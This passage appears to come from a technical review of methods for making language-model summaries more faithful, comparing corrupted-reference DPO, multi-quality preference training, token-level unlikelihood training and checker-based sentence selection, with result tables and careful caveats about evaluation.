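| Swapped names and figures only | 71% |
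| Swaps, plus light paraphrasing with additions | 77% |
| Swaps, plus heavy paraphrasing with additions | 71% |

Swapped details alone didn't help, which fits the objection that such errors are unlike real ones. Heavy rewriting didn't help either. But the differences are only a few points, and the best result has a standard deviation of four points, so the ranking may be due to chance. Even light paraphrasing may introduce a length difference, because writers who are invited to add detail and do so usually make the sentence longer, and the model could then learn to be brief.

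The main experiment compared four sizes of Qwen2.5. Each cell below gives the results before training, after supervised fine-tuning on the references, and after DPO. GPT-4o scored completeness and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Parameters | Supported statements | Completeness | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 72%, 73%, 77% | 2.57, 2.54, 2.66 | 3.60, 3.52, 3.56 |
| 1.5 billion | 81%, 84%, 86% | 3.22, 3.15, 3.20 | 4.30, 4.02, 4.23 |
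| 3 billion | 91%, 93%, 93% | 3.30, 3.52, 3.43 | 4.53, 4.59, 4.48 |
| 7 billion | 95%, 96%, 96% | 3.30, 3.79, 3.80 | 4.60, 4.72, 4.73 |

For the two smaller models, DPO improved faithfulness more than fine-tuning did, without an obvious cost to completeness. For the larger two it added nothing. The larger models already had few unsupported statements left to remove, and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the bad examples, so its errors may have been too crude to teach them much. (The smallest model's gain over its starting point is also uncertain, because another table in the paper puts that starting point at 74%.)

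Coherence fell slightly after DPO in the three smaller models and rose in the largest. None of the changes is big enough to show that the pairs improved or harmed coherence. A summary can read well even when its names and figures are wrong, so there is little reason to expect pairs of this kind to affect coherence.

GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries for this comparison, and no people read them. It had no part in making the preference pairs, so it is a more independent judge than the checker that built a dataset. On summaries that people had already labeled, it found 97% of statements supported in the clean ones and 81% in those with hallucinations. Its ratings of completeness and coherence are less trustworthy here, because it was shown the reference summary, described as the best possible. DPO had trained the models to prefer such references, so they could have scored higher by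 resembling them.

Lakara and colleagues also tried giving each reference several corrupted versions instead of one. This usually worked less well than ordinary pairs.

### Feedback on several qualities at once

A checker that looks only for unsupported claims leaves coverage unprotected, as the models that shortened their output to satisfy an entailment reward showed. Song and colleagues tested whether adding other qualities to the feedback would help. They collected 14,000 documents of seven kinds, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings. Llama 3 70B then judged about 125,000 summaries of them on three measures:

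- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that the source supports.
- Completeness is the share of the source's key facts that the summary includes.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

They averaged the three scores for each summary. The preferred summary in a pair had to average at least 80%, and the rejected one had to average at least 20 points less. This rule can favor the less accurate summary. For example, a summary with scores of 75%, 100% and 100% averages 92%, so it would be preferred to one with scores of 100%, 60% and 50%, which averages 70%, even though a quarter of the first summary's sentences are unsupported.

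The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs. They also trained versions on pairs chosen for one quality alone. The table gives automatic scores on new documents:

| Qualities used to choose the pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
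| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| All three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together raised completeness by three points and kept most of the improvement in faithfulness, whereas training for conciseness alone lowered completeness by nine points. Training for faithfulness alone lowered completeness by less than one point, so the feared tradeoff between accuracy and coverage barely appeared. The tradeoff was clearer in training for completeness alone, which made the summaries slightly less faithful.

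When the judge scored three qualities separately from 1 to 5, the trained model did no better on average than when the judge gave one overall score. The large improvement came only when the judge checked sentences and key facts one by one. The makeup of the pairs suggests that the rough scores had mostly separated newer systems from older ones.

The same method chose the pairs and produced the automatic scores, so a model could score well by suiting that method's quirks. Song and colleagues report the same trends with GPT-4o as the scorer. They also paid crowd workers to check 70 summaries from each of six models, with three people on each task. The workers verified facts and matched each summary against a list of key facts, which should make errors harder to overlook than if they had just picked a favorite.

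| Checked by people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on all three | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

The share of unfaithful sentences fell from about 10% to 2%, and the small model outperformed one nearly ten times its size. These results are the best evidence here that pairs chosen by automatic checkers can improve faithfulness and coverage together. The gain in completeness is less certain than the other two gains, because it was only six points on 70 summaries. The human test did not include the models trained on a single quality, so the evidence that they lose coverage comes only from automatic evaluation.

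Song and colleagues didn't have anyone score coherence because they considered language models already good at it. The closest thing they measured was how much new wording a summary contained, since they expected copied sentences to fit together badly. DPO barely changed this score (from 0.696 to 0.691), while supervised fine-tuning on the best available summaries lowered it to 0.588. The score is weak evidence of whether readers could follow the summaries, because a summary written entirely in new words can still mention a character it never introduced.

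The same feedback was less useful in other forms. Supervised fine-tuning on the best summary of each document raised faithfulness to 89.4% but lowered completeness to 55.1%. Fitting a reward model to the feedback and using PPO gave worse results than no training. The researchers suspect that the reward model, which was no larger than the summarizer, couldn't judge summaries accurately enough. They also tried about 5,000 pairs with inserted errors from an earlier project. These slightly lowered the average of the three scores, while 5,000 of their own pairs raised it by seven points. The inserted-error pairs covered only clinical notes and only faithfulness, so their poor results on interviews and news are unsurprising.

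### Penalizing only the wrong words

In a preference pair, a whole summary is rejected even if most of it is fine. In the flawed summaries that Llama 3.1 8B wrote of CNN/DailyMail articles for Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens as unfaithful. Their method uses those marks directly in training. They had four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, summarize news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. The resulting training set had about 112,000 summaries, some clean and some flawed.

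The models then imitated the clean summaries as in ordinary fine-tuning. For the flawed ones, the researchers compared three ways of discouraging the marked words:

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training, so the loss for a marked word is log *p* instead of −log *p*.
- Unlikelihood training uses a loss of −log(1 − *p*).
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on flawed ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in parameters to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

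Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent differ in a way that affects readability. Suppose a model gives the false word "three" a probability of 0.4. The unlikelihood loss is 0.51, and it falls to 0.01 once the probability reaches 0.01, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. With gradient ascent, the loss falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the probability down. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only when the flawed summaries had a tiny weight. With more weight, it destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, while unlikelihood training stayed stable.

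On chat conversations, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on clean summaries alone gave a consistency score of 4.58 out of 5. Gradient ascent raised it to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave these scores, so the gains may partly reflect how GPT-4o judges summaries. AlignScore, which was not used in training, also rose, from 0.900 to between 0.918 and 0.928. This is some evidence that the gains are real, but in Tamber and colleagues' tests AlignScore did little better than chance on summaries from newer models. BARTScore mostly fell, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable here because it depends on word probabilities, which their training deliberately lowers.

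They used no human judges and did not compare their methods with DPO, so it isn't known whether marking the wrong words works better than rejecting the whole summary. One of their examples shows why somebody should read the output. Pam asks Robert to collect balloons for a birthday, and he tells her to text him the store's address. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a summary that wrongly says Robert provides the address. Unlikelihood training corrected the error. Task vector negation, which had the highest average score, produced a summary in which Pam also asks for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

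### Choosing sentences instead of training

A checker can also improve summaries without any training. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) applies the idea behind best-of-*N* sampling to sentences. A model writes 12 summaries of a source, and a program pools their sentences. The program scores each sentence for relevance and for support in the source, then picks three that score well and don't repeat each other. It puts them in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

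MiniCheck supplied the support scores. Wang and colleagues also evaluated the results with four checkers not used in the selection, so their study shows how far a gain on one checker carries over to others. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B before and after selection. In Multi-News, each summary covers several articles.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail | Multi-News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCheck (used for selection) | 76.0 → 87.6 | 60.5 → 83.2 |
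| FactCC | 46.8 → 51.6 | 38.4 → 53.7 |
| AlignScore | 75.1 → 79.6 | 59.0 → 72.6 |
| FactKB | 98.5 → 98.6 | 91.0 → 98.3 |
| FaithLens | 99.1 → 98.9 | 68.5 → 95.1 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the score rose by nearly 12 points on MiniCheck, the checker used to select the pairs. It rose by less than five points on two of the other checkers and hardly at all on the last two, where scores were already high. Reporting only the MiniCheck score would have overstated the improvement. On Multi-News, the gains were large on nearly every checker, so they can't all be due to MiniCheck's quirks.

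People also preferred the selected sentences, choosing them in 61 of 100 blind comparisons on CNN/DailyMail and the ordinary summary in 26. Half the comparisons used Llama and half used BART. The average rating for consistency with the source rose from 4.03 to 4.47 out of 5. Only one person judged each comparison, so agreement between raters could not be measured.

The evidence conflicts on coverage. Raters found the selected summaries more relevant (4.34 compared with 3.71), but for Llama on CNN/DailyMail, the share of word pairs they had in common with the reference summaries fell by about two-thirds. CNN/DailyMail references are a poor standard, so the raters' scores deserve more weight. Still, a drop that large suggests that the selected sentences often covered different material from the references. Selection also can't add a fact that is missing from all 12 drafts.

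Coherence was the only quality on which the ordinary summaries scored higher, and the gap was small (4.42 compared with 4.36). The program takes each selected sentence from a draft without the sentences that led up to it. With three sentences about one news story, readers can usually fill the gaps. A long summary assembled this way would have many more places where "she" or "the lawsuit" refers to something explained only in the draft that sentence came from.
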